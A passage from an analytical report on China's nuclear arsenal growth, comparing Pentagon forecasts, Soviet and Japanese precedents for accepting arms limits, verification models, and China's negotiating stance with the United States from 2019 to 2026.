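| 2020, Pentagon | Double the low 200s within a decade | More than 400 by 2022, low 600s by 2024 |
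| 2021, Pentagon | 700 by 2027 and up to 1,000 by 2030 | About 620 in January 2026 |
| 2022, Pentagon | About 1,500 by 2035 | Too early to judge |

The first two projections were much too high, and the third was much too low. In 2020, the Pentagon expected China to take ten years to double its arsenal, but the arsenal tripled in about four. Forecasters seem to have misjudged Chinese leaders' decisions more than China's technology. The older projections assumed a buildup that those leaders had not ordered, and the 2020 projection underestimated the size of the actual buildup.

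The more recent projections may contain the same mistake. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate from 2019 to 2023 out to 2030, and that the same method produced the figure of 1,500 warheads for 2035. They still consider this growth feasible if China fills its silos and makes more plutonium. But China would have to add about 95 warheads a year to pass 1,000 by the start of 2030, or 76 a year to pass it by the end of that year. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 in 2025. At that rate, it would have only about 720 at the end of 2030.

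### How long catching up would take

How long China needs to catch up depends on how fast it builds warheads and which American number it is trying to match. The table starts from 620 Chinese warheads in January 2026 and keeps the American figures constant.

| Warheads added per year | To reach 1,000 | To reach 1,550, the old cap on deployed US warheads | To reach 3,700, the US stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
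| 20 | 19 years (2045) | 47 years (2072) | 154 years (2180) |
| 50 | 8 years (2033) | 19 years (2044) | 62 years (2087) |
| 100 | 4 years (2029) | 9 years (2035) | 31 years (2056) |

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump predicted that China would match the American stockpile within ten years, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons 'hot and heavy'*. China would have to add 308 warheads a year to do so, about three times its fastest recent pace. Reaching 1,550 warheads in the same period would take 93 a year, which is possible. In February 2025 Trump had predicted that China would be even in five or six years, and Stokes suggested in Defense One that Trump probably had the number of deployed American warheads in mind.

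That comparison sets China's whole stockpile against only part of the US stockpile. If China had 1,550 warheads, the United States would still have more than twice as many in its stockpile. China would still have very few by New START's count of deployed warheads, but it could add hundreds to that count by mounting existing warheads on missiles. Politicians in either country could therefore use accurate numbers to claim or deny that China had reached parity, and their dates for parity could differ by many years.

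Stokes expects China to seek at least enough weapons for a stalemate in its own region, which he thinks would take no more than 1,000 warheads. China could then stop, go on to about 1,500, or try to match or surpass the whole American stockpile. Reaching 1,500 would fit Xi's timetable for modernising the armed forces by 2035, and matching the American stockpile would fit his aim of a "world-class military" by mid-century. But nobody has shown that Xi set a warhead target for either date.

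### Fear of an American first strike

In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), the security scholars Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan stress China's fear of American missile defences and conventional precision weapons, two threats that reinforce each other.

Much of what China has done would help against these threats, including placing the silos far inland and preparing to launch on warning. In July 2021 China also tested a weapon that flew around the world before releasing a glider, which came close to its target. Kristensen and colleagues say missile defences could find such a weapon hard to track. It would add little more to China's prestige than an ordinary missile would, but it would be useful to a country worried about interceptors.

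The fear has outlasted the first years of the buildup. *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers in November 2026, according to a Bulgarian summary, *Страх в Китай*. Some of the researchers warned that artificial intelligence could help the United States find and target Chinese missiles faster, making a first strike look more feasible. Such worries could make Beijing less willing to accept limits. China may also decide it needs more warheads to be safe even if the United States builds no more weapons, because better detection would lower the share of Chinese missiles that survived a first strike.

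Zhao doubts that technical threats of this kind are the main reason for the buildup. Most Chinese nuclear experts had thought modest improvements would be enough, so their advice does not explain why the leadership chose such a large expansion. The timing is also hard to explain this way, because the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, but China's arsenal did not begin to grow quickly until much later. The threat may have grown slowly, and China was poorer in 2002, which could explain the delay but not the size of the expansion.

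The choice of silos is also hard to explain as a response to precise weapons, because a government worried about them would probably invest in mobile missiles or submarines. China has built more of these too. Hundreds of fixed silos make sense as a way to use up an attacker's warheads, even if some are empty, because the attacker cannot be sure which ones to ignore. They also make sense if Chinese leaders wanted a large force quickly and did not mind the Americans seeing it.

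### Evidence that fits more than one motive

If Zhao is right that the main motive is political, the silos are meant to change how Washington treats China, and their visibility is an advantage. But Chinese officials have said little about the silos when they could have presented them as proof of national strength. That fits a country hiding its weaknesses better than one advertising its status. However, China also paraded several new nuclear missiles through Beijing in September 2025, which fits a search for status well.

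The US Department of Defense thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to discourage other countries from joining a conventional war, as well as to deter a nuclear attack. A missile able to survive an American strike and hit Los Angeles would serve both purposes, so nobody can tell from a photograph of its silo which one it was built for.

Kristensen and colleagues think China probably built the silos for several reasons, including to protect against a first strike, counter American missile defences, respond to improvements in Russian and Indian forces, and gain national prestige. This is the most believable account, but it makes it harder to predict where the buildup will stop. Officers who care about surviving a first strike might be satisfied at 900 warheads while political leaders still wanted more.

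A buildup can also continue after it has served its original purpose. Stokes argued in Defense One that jobs and bureaucratic interests make production lines hard to shut down. He thought the main restraint might be the Communist Party's memory of the Soviet Union, where heavy military spending contributed to economic stagnation and collapse. China's economy is much stronger than the Soviet one was, but it is slowing, and the country's armed forces will have to spend more and more to maintain their existing ships and aircraft.

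### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system for the United States, may help show which motive matters most. It would include interceptors in space, and SIPRI cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. China and Russia called the project "deeply destabilizing" in May 2025, and their officials met in Moscow that November to discuss missile defence. By December the Pentagon had awarded 18 contracts for prototype space interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association.

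The project cannot have caused the buildup, because China began digging the desert silos in 2020, but it could affect how large the arsenal gets. Suppose the United States added 100 interceptors, each of which could stop one warhead. To offset them, China would need 100 more warheads to survive a first strike. It would have to build 1,000 more if only a tenth of its arsenal survived, but only about 100 more if launch on warning saved nearly all its missiles.

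China's best response also depends on the type of interceptor. Some of the planned ones would hit a missile shortly after launch, before it released its warheads, and so destroy all of them at once. Against these, China would do better to build more missiles, or ones that are harder to hit, than to add warheads to each missile. Extra warheads and decoys would be more useful against a defence that works later in flight, because each one would give it another target.

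Even a force built only for secure retaliation may therefore have no fixed stopping point. Its size depends on how many warheads Chinese planners think they need for enough to get through American defences, and an American president can raise that number by announcing a new defence, even one that may never work. China would probably have to start building before it knew whether the defence worked, since its silos, reactors and warhead factories take years to complete.

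Cancelling Golden Dome or making it much smaller would test China's motive better than building it would. If China added warheads in response to Golden Dome, its motive would still be disputed, because those who think it wants leverage or status expect more warheads anyway. If the project were cancelled or cut back and China then stopped at around 900 warheads, fear of losing its ability to retaliate would look like the main cause. That explanation would look much less likely if China instead put missiles with several warheads into the silos and used its new reactors to make plutonium for weapons. China's arsenal grew slowly in 2025, but it is too early to read that as a response to Golden Dome, because the warheads finished that year probably reflected decisions made well before Washington awarded the first contracts for space interceptors.

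## What other trailing powers did when they caught up

Since nobody can tell from China's silos and reactors where its buildup will stop, this section looks at what other governments did after closing a similar gap. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union. It refused a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind the United States in missiles, and signed one in 1972, after it had built more than 1,000 ICBMs. That history closely fits the expectation that China will accept limits once it has caught up. But much else changed in those eight years, and other countries that trailed a rival behaved differently.

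### The freeze that Moscow refused

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze in a message to an 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. He announced the message on 21 January 1964 in his *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference*. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, says the freeze would have held American and Soviet ICBMs, medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. The Soviet Union had fewer than 50 ICBMs during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 and had only begun to catch up when Johnson made his proposal.

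*Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan* (1964), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, attacked the plan on 12 March as an excuse for the United States to concentrate on medium-range and battlefield weapons. He also complained that it would leave "enormous" existing stockpiles untouched and would not stop Britain from getting American Polaris missiles. In that report he did not mention that the Soviet Union was behind, but his complaint about existing stockpiles resembles Beijing's current request that the largest nuclear powers cut first.

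American officials sometimes saw arms control as a way to stay ahead. In July 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed banning all but small nuclear tests. One of its arguments, according to the agency's once-secret history (1968), was that a treaty would preserve the American lead in small thermonuclear warheads, where the Soviet Union could otherwise catch up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, in part because the Soviet Union was already ahead in large weapons and could use the permitted small tests to catch up in the rest.

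Inspections were another obstacle to Johnson's freeze, unrelated to who was ahead. The American plan called for extensive inspections on each side's territory, which Moscow rejected, as it usually did. American officials also worried that inspectors might learn about US warheads and the devices that help them get past missile defences, and privately decided that inspections of missile factories would not be in the American interest. Coe and Vaynman think the freeze failed because neither side could check on the other without exposing its own secrets, and they mention the gap in numbers only in a footnote. If they are right, the Soviet Union might also have refused a freeze at equal numbers.

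Johnson tried again in January 1966. He asked the conference to keep exploring the freeze and offered to discuss "significant reductions" if it made progress, according to his *Message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee on Its Reconvening in Geneva*. Moscow did not take up the offer, perhaps partly because of the Vietnam War. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviets reacted with hostility to the American escalation there, and relations stayed nearly frozen for much of the next two years. On 1 July 1968 the two governments announced that they intended to negotiate on strategic weapons, as Yuri Nazarkin, who later headed the Soviet arms control delegation, recounts in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021). By then the Soviet missile force was approaching the size of the American one.

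### What SALT I capped

The negotiations opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. A five-year interim agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze launchers for long-range missiles at these levels.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
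| Missile launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Total launchers allowed at any one time | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The totals are lower than the sums of the ceilings because each country could reach its submarine ceiling only by retiring older launchers.

Moscow therefore signed a freeze that preserved a Soviet lead. Washington could accept this because SALT I left out bombers, of which it had many more, and did not count warheads. The United States had roughly twice as many warheads on long-range weapons as the Soviet Union did, and by later estimates the total Soviet stockpile did not pass the American one until the late 1970s.

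So when the Soviet Union signed, it had caught up in launchers but not in warheads. If China behaved the same way, it would not need 3,700 warheads before accepting some kind of limit. But China has already passed the United States in ICBM launchers without showing the same interest in a cap. Someone who believes the catch-up forecast could attribute this to China being much further behind in warheads than Moscow was, but the Soviet case does not show how small the warhead gap would have to be before China accepted a limit.

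### Why Moscow signed in 1972

Missile defence was as important in the negotiations as the number of missiles. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat whom Nazarkin quotes, recalled that at the start the United States mainly wanted to limit missile defences, where the Soviet Union was making progress, while Moscow wanted to limit offensive weapons because the Americans had a "huge advantage" in them. This is almost the reverse of the usual account, in which Moscow feared American defences. In May 1971, after a year and a half of talks, the two sides agreed to pursue a permanent treaty on defences along with some restrictions on offensive weapons.

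If Timerbaev was right, the Soviet Union wanted offensive limits partly because it was still behind, which would mean that trailing powers don't always avoid such limits. A freeze in 1964 would have stopped a Soviet buildup that had barely started. By 1969 Moscow had many more missiles and could hope that a treaty would keep the Americans from pulling further ahead. China might reason the same way if it came to fear an American buildup more than it valued its own.

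Soviet leaders took years to accept limits on missile defences. In January 1964, five days before Johnson's announcement, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up building large missile defences, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Soviet leaders disliked the idea because they had already started work on a system to defend Moscow, and they thought of defensive weapons as moral and offensive ones as immoral. By 1972 they had changed their minds, and cost was probably one of the reasons.

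China is under much less financial pressure than the Soviet Union was. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA estimated in 1978 that the Soviet Union spent 11 to 13 per cent of its national income on its armed forces. Most outside estimates for China today are around 2 per cent. Chinese leaders may still want to save money, but an arms race would have to become much more expensive to push them towards a treaty as hard as it pushed Moscow.

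Better relations also helped, though the two governments did not need to be friendly to start talking. Benjamin Bonin's dissertation on nuclear rivals, *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (2016), points out that the talks began in the middle of the Vietnam War, while both countries were arming heavily. By 1972, Moscow had another reason to seek better relations. It had come close to war with China in 1969, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing three months before he went to Moscow to sign SALT I. A Soviet leader who worried about facing the United States and China together had good reason to reach an agreement with Washington.

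Coe and Vaynman treat satellites as the most important factor. By the time of SALT I, American satellites could reliably count Soviet silos and submarines, so Washington dropped its demand for inspections, the demand Moscow had objected to most. Johnson had proposed limiting missiles, but satellites could not count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators turned to limiting launchers instead.

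The United States had also changed what it wanted. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that Nixon combined them when he negotiated the ABM Treaty. In the 1960s Washington had wanted to preserve its lead in missiles. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs and was still building, so even an unequal freeze appealed to the Americans. The growth of the Soviet force may therefore have made a deal possible by changing minds in Washington as much as in Moscow.

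### More warheads on the same launchers

While SALT I was in force, the United States and the Soviet Union were fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Lewis (1983), writing in *Physics Today*, explained that this raises the number of warheads while lowering their total explosive power. The United States replaced the missiles in 550 of its 1,054 silos with a model that carried three warheads, which raised its ICBM warheads from 1,054 to 2,154 without any new silos. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for its largest missiles, which could eventually carry ten warheads each.

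Some American politicians had foreseen this. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for both countries to suspend further deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Its foreign relations committee called this "a fleeting opportunity" and warned that new systems might make meaningful agreements impossible, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Meaningful agreements did prove possible, but the committee was right to worry about the weapons. By 1990 each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads under the counting rules that negotiators were then drawing up.

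Those rules were part of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes it as the first agreement to make major cuts in both warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them, after the "mere freeze" of the SALT years. START I limited each country to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Moscow accepted these substantial cuts about 20 years after it had caught up in missile launchers.

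Missile defence caused much of the later delay. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced plans for defences that would include weapons in space. Soviet negotiators then refused to cut offensive weapons unless the United States promised to stay in the ABM Treaty, at first for 15 to 20 years and later for ten. Nazarkin writes that this condition kept the START talks deadlocked. In September 1989 Moscow dropped the condition and said instead that it would be free to leave START if the Americans broke the ABM Treaty. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Moscow did not leave START.

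This history gives little reason to expect that equal numbers will be enough to make China accept limits. The Soviet Union had at least as many missiles as the United States throughout the 1980s and still held up an arms treaty for years over a US missile defence system that never worked as planned. Chinese officials who study the case may also notice that Moscow gave way on missile defence and that Washington later left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Moscow had been trying to protect.

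The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* argued in the early 1980s that talks were failing mainly because Moscow rejected parity as their goal. The growth in Soviet warheads since 1972 gave that argument some support. But Moscow signed a treaty with equal ceilings after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Heritage was at least too sure that Moscow would never do so, although a different Soviet leader might well have refused.

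### Limits that Japan and China accepted while behind

Japan accepted a formally inferior position in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which let it keep 315,000 tons of battleships and other large "capital ships" while the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000. Japan was a rising power, but it could not hope to outbuild the United States. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Three-fifths of the American tonnage was probably enough to defend Japan's own waters, particularly since the US Navy had to guard two oceans.

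The bargain did not last. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships and equal tonnage in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers still found this humiliating, and a nationalist shot the prime minister whose government had accepted it. In the mid-1930s Japan demanded an equal ceiling with the United States and Britain, which refused. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits on its navy lapsed at the end of 1936.

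Japan had by then built closer to its allowance than the United States had, so the real gap was narrower than the ratio. This fits the forecast that a trailing power becomes less willing to accept limits as it grows stronger. But Japan had also seized Manchuria, and its military had gained much more influence over the government. Coe and Vaynman blame political changes of this kind for Japan's exit. Nobody offered Japan an equal treaty, so we can't know whether it would have kept to one. Americans believed that equality would give Japan superiority in the western Pacific, where all its ships would be. An equal ceiling on nuclear weapons could raise a similar worry about Taiwan, although distance matters much less to ICBMs than to battleships.

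China itself accepted something like a freeze in 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after conducting 45 tests to the United States' 1,050. As Wu notes, this limited its ability to design new warheads and make sure that they worked. But the ban has the same rule for everyone, so China did not have to formally accept an inferior position. It also finished a final series of tests shortly before signing, and neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union made a similar choice in August 1963, five months before Johnson proposed his freeze. It gave up tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but kept the right to test underground. Both cases suggest that a trailing power may accept a limit that preserves its disadvantage if the terms are formally equal and it can still build the weapons it most needs. A cap on Chinese warheads would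 be harder to accept because it would directly limit the size of the force.

### What a comparison of nuclear rivals found

Bonin compared arms control between nuclear-armed rivals from 1949 to the mid-2010s. He divided the rivalries into periods and used qualitative comparative analysis, which scores each case on several conditions and looks for combinations that tend to accompany an outcome. This method is useful when there are too few cases for ordinary statistics and no single cause is likely to be enough to produce the outcome.

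Bonin's conditions were the balance of nuclear and conventional forces, the intensity of the rivalry, and the similarity of the two countries' nuclear doctrines, including their policies on first use. The outcomes ranged from confidence-building measures to limits on weapons to reductions. The traditional theory is that rivals accept arms control when both are sure they can retaliate. Bonin concludes that the balance of forces matters, but that its effect depends on how hostile the rivals are and how similar their doctrines are.

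India and Pakistan had roughly equal nuclear forces when Bonin wrote, and both had good economic and diplomatic reasons to stop competing. They had agreed on some confidence-building measures but no ceilings, and were enlarging and improving their arsenals, so equality was not enough to produce limits. Bonin calls the American and Chinese case one of "dually reinforcing asymmetry", meaning that the two countries differ in both the size of their forces and their ideas about using them. A larger Chinese arsenal would remove only the difference in size. The two would still differ over no first use, which China has pledged and the United States never has, unless China's thinking changed along with its weapons.

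The study is unavoidably limited because only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have ever agreed to binding ceilings on their nuclear forces. Dividing their rivalry into periods adds cases, but all of them involve the same governments and habits. The comparison is therefore better evidence that equality can fail to produce limits than of what does produce them.

### When inspections are too dangerous

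Coe and Vaynman reason that an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves them in much the same relative position, so both should prefer an agreement. The familiar explanation for why rivals fail to reach one is that each fears the other will cheat. But inspectors could catch cheating if governments let them in, so Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so often keep them out.

In their model, one country might secretly arm and the other tries to detect it. An agreement holds only if the country that might cheat has more to lose than to gain. Leaving out the discount for future losses, the condition is roughly:

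(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *T*

*p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that monitors spot it if it has not yet succeeded, *S* is how much more the agreement is worth than having none, and *T* is the expected net gain from cheating. The cheat loses *S* if monitors detect the programme or if the finished weapons come to light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 20, *T* is 11 and *p* is 10 per cent. Monitors then need *d* to be at least 50 per cent, because at that level the cheat's chance of losing *S* is 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55, and the expected loss is 0.55 × 20 = 11, which equals *T*.

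If satellites and spies can catch enough violations alone, the two countries can make a deal without inspectors. If not, they need inspections, which may also show the inspecting country where to strike. Suppose satellites alone would catch 30 per cent of violations, and any inspections that raised this above 40 per cent would reveal so many missile bases that an attack became tempting. No agreement would then work if the inspecting country needed to catch more than 40 per cent.

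This explains much of the history. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, so the naval treaties of the 1920s needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories and army reserves were harder to watch. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces for fear of revealing how weak they were, and the interwar powers never agreed to limit such forces. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors who wanted to enter his palaces and security offices, even though Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. He did so because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors found.

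Governments can sometimes design inspections that verify a treaty without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for what became the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were using secrecy partly to hide incompetence, and dropped their opposition to inspectors.

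The model partly supports the idea that a larger Chinese force would make limits easier. Coe and Vaynman note that a ceiling of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Similarly, 50 secret warheads would affect the balance less if China had 1,500 than if it had 600, so Washington might accept lighter inspections. A larger force might also be safer to open to inspection, as Savelyev's argument about targets implies. Neither effect would require China to match the size of the US arsenal.

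But the model does not explain China's refusal very well. If fear of inspections were the main obstacle, Beijing should find it fairly easy to discuss a cap on silos, which satellites can count. Its reluctance suggests that it wants to keep building, distrusts where the talks would lead, or sees little benefit in an agreement. Coe and Vaynman allow for agreements that are worth too little to either side, but they say less about why a government would value one so little.

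In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics. She argues that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control by making rivals unsure what to expect from each other. Gorbachev's rise fits this argument, but Japan's case shows that political change can also destroy an agreement. If she is right, a change of leadership in Beijing could affect China's willingness to accept limits more than the addition of a few hundred warheads.

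### How far China resembles the Soviet Union

The Soviet case shows that a trailing power can refuse a freeze, build quickly and then agree to limits without having matched its rival in everything. It doesn't show that catching up made Moscow sign, because the satellites, the bargain over missile defence and the opening to China all came in the same few years. With only one close precedent, nobody can tell whether the agreement would still have happened if one of these causes had been absent.

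Radzinsky identifies two differences that further weaken the comparison with China. Soviet leaders, unlike the Chinese strategists he read, valued numerical parity for its own sake, so once they reached it, they wanted to protect it. The Soviet Union had also largely accepted the political situation in Europe by the 1970s, whereas China wants to change Taiwan's status. A treaty that helped freeze the military situation around Taiwan would therefore be less welcome in Beijing than détente in Europe was in Moscow. In addition, Moscow had to negotiate with only one other nuclear superpower, while any limit on China would raise the question of what weapons Russia may keep.

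Even if China followed the Soviet path and accepted limits after catching up, the United States could still face a growing Chinese arsenal. The Soviet Union capped its launchers soon after matching the American number, but it kept adding warheads for most of the next two decades. China could do the same by accepting a ceiling on silos and then replacing single-warhead missiles with ones that carry three. To prevent this, the United States would have to ask for a limit on warheads from the start, which would require inspections of a kind that China has never allowed.

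## How China's conduct in talks changed from 2019 to 2026

The Soviet Union signed a freeze eight years after refusing one. China has been expanding its arsenal quickly for nearly that long, and SIPRI's estimate of its stockpile has more than doubled since 2019. If a larger arsenal changes how China negotiates, some of the change may already be visible in its dealings with the United States.

The table sets SIPRI's estimate for January of each year beside what China did that year.

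| Year | Chinese stockpile | Risk reduction | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 290 | Nothing new | Refused three-way talks |
| 2020 | 320 | Nothing new | Refused unless the US came down to China's level |
| 2022 | 350 | Joined a five-power statement against nuclear war | No change |
| 2023 | 410 | Held talks with Washington in November | No change |
| 2024 | 500 | Proposed a no-first-use treaty, suspended the talks, gave notice of a missile test | No change |
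| 2025 | 600 | Published a white paper with reservations | Rejected Trump's denuclearisation talks |
| 2026 | 620 | Raised the idea of site visits, gave notice of a missile test, agreed to a three-way dialogue | Refused in September and October, agreed to nothing in November |

China's position on arms limits has barely changed. It became more cooperative on risk reduction in 2023, less so in 2024 and more so again in 2026, while its arsenal grew throughout.

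### Trump's first attempt

Trump's first administration began asking for a three-way treaty in the spring of 2019. That May the Chinese foreign ministry said China would not join any such talks. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American side set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph. About two weeks later Fu Cong made his offer to join talks "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

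Trump kept pressing until the end of his term. On 16 October 2020 he opposed extending New START and called for "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that would include China, according to Kurdistan 24's *Trump Says Xi Responded 'Very Positively' to Potential U.S.-China-Russia Nuclear Deal*. He lost the election a few weeks later, and Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years without China. China had faced no penalty for refusing to join. Its refusal is also little evidence of how arsenal size affects its willingness to accept limits, because the American stockpile was then about 12 times the size of China's and all three forecasts would have predicted a refusal.

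### The 2022 statement and the 2023 talks

On 3 January 2022 China joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (White House, 2022) also called avoiding war among the five and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". Feng considers this the closest China had ever come to a multilateral agreement on strategic risks, though the statement was not binding. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and Feng writes that the five have not agreed on risk reduction since.

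China was willing to sign a declaration of this kind when it had an estimated 350 warheads and was in the middle of its largest expansion. Analysts had found the desert silo fields the summer before. It is therefore hard to attribute a similar declaration in 2026 to later growth in its arsenal.

In August 2023 China's Foreign Ministry submitted its *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* to a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper set out what Beijing was willing to discuss, including no first use, lower alert levels, nuclear weapons based in other countries and missile defences. Most of these would require changes from the United States, while China already pledges no first use and keeps no nuclear weapons abroad. The ministry insisted that risk reduction was "no substitute" for disarmament, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs substantially.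 But it favoured "maintaining dialogue and communication" on strategic risks and nuclear policies, which is close to what Xi accepted at Shenzhen three years later.

American and Chinese officials met that November, shortly before Biden and Xi's summit in California, for the first such discussions in nearly five years. The Americans asked for more openness about China's forces and for practical steps to reduce risks, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute. China called the meeting "consultations", and the two sides reportedly made little progress. Still, Beijing had agreed to discuss nuclear weapons directly with Washington when China's arsenal was only about a ninth the size of America's.

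### An offer and a walkout in 2024

In July 2024 China proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a treaty on no first use of nuclear weapons, an idea that was already 30 years old. The treaty would have required little of China, which already makes that promise. The United States would have given up the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend an ally that was losing a conventional war. ECFR notes that critics call such a treaty unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. Inspectors who can count silos have no way to check what a president would order in a war.

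The offer did not cap anyone's weapons, so it was not movement on limits. It might count as movement on risk reduction if China had been ready to discuss how to make the promise believable, for instance by agreeing how each side would keep its warheads in peacetime. But China was more obviously inviting the others to adopt its own policy.

That same month China suspended the talks it had begun with the United States in November. A Chinese official said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" needed to continue. SIPRI had raised its estimate of the Chinese stockpile by 90 warheads over the previous year, to 500. That growth cannot explain why China began the talks in November and suspended them eight months later, but the dispute over Taiwan explains at least the suspension.

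China still offered some reassurance after the suspension. Two months later, in September 2024, it notified the United States and others before firing a missile into the Pacific. It gave notice again before a test in July 2026, which Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts as only its third in that ocean, after one in the 1980s and the 2024 launch. But according to ECFR, Beijing has rejected calls to commit to notifying Washington of future launches. It apparently sees the value of giving notice but wants to decide case by case.

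### The rejection in 2025

When Trump returned to office, he began calling for "denuclearisation" talks with Russia and China. In May 2025 Beijing and Moscow issued a joint statement against his plan for Golden Dome. According to ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025), they complained that the plan denied the link between offensive and defensive weapons, the basis of the 1972 agreements. In August the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun turned down three-way talks because the arsenals were so unequal.

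The white paper followed in November. It repeats several main points of the ministry's August 2023 paper almost word for word, including the reservations about risk reduction. Between the two papers, SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose by almost half, from 410 to 600 warheads, with no visible effect on the published position. However, governments often reuse old language, and a change of mind might appear in a leader's private talks before it reached an official text.

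### What Xi told Trump in May and September

Trump tried again after New START expired in February 2026. In Beijing that May, he proposed a three-way limit on warheads to Xi. On the flight home, he told reporters "I got a very positive response" and "This is the beginning." Kurdistan 24 quoted a summary of the results by Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, which included a trade council and an investment council but no nuclear talks.

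Days later Xi signed a declaration with Putin. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders criticised Washington for letting New START expire and called Golden Dome a threat to strategic stability. Xi was blaming the United States for ending the kind of limits he would not accept himself. In June a defence ministry spokesman, Chen Xi, repeated that China kept its forces at the "minimum level" and urged others to stop speculating about an expansion, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026).

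Trump may well have heard something positive in May. China has officially favoured abolishing all nuclear weapons since it first tested one, so Xi can sincerely agree that there should be fewer of them without accepting any limit on China's own. Trump gave a similar account after Shenzhen, telling Reuters that Xi agreed with him on the "concept".

When the two presidents met again in Washington in September, Trump repeated his support for a three-way negotiation. A US official told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that Xi had not left open the possibility of such talks and had pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals. The official added that Chinese officials routinely use this argument to avoid any discussion that could limit their stockpile before it is on par with the American one, though this is an American interpretation of Chinese motives. Xi's argument, as the official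 described it, is a reason not to negotiate now, but we can't tell from it what he would do at parity.

Beijing repeated the point in public in October. Asked on 16 October about Trump's claim that he was in talks with Russia and China on denuclearisation, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States should first meet its special responsibility for disarmament, according to China Radio International's Korean service (2026). The same day, Li Chijiang, the Chinese disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic cuts, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

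By SIPRI's count, that state is Russia, which has 700 more warheads stockpiled than the United States. Li clearly meant the United States, because he went on to criticise the pursuit of "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", a phrase from Trump's national security strategy. In 2023 and 2025, the Chinese government addressed the demand to "countries" with the largest arsenals. The change to the singular could be a translator's choice, and Mao was answering a question about Trump. But if Beijing now expects cuts only from Washington, its objection depends more on which country has the weapons than on the size of the arsenal.

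### Site visits and the accusation of testing

Despite these public refusals, officials were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, which China had suggested earlier in the year, according to one of CNN's sources. They talked about visiting the American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the United States was also open to discussing test sites. The conversations were informal and mostly took place on the sidelines of meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. Trump and Xi did not take up the idea in September, but American officials planned to keep pursuing it.

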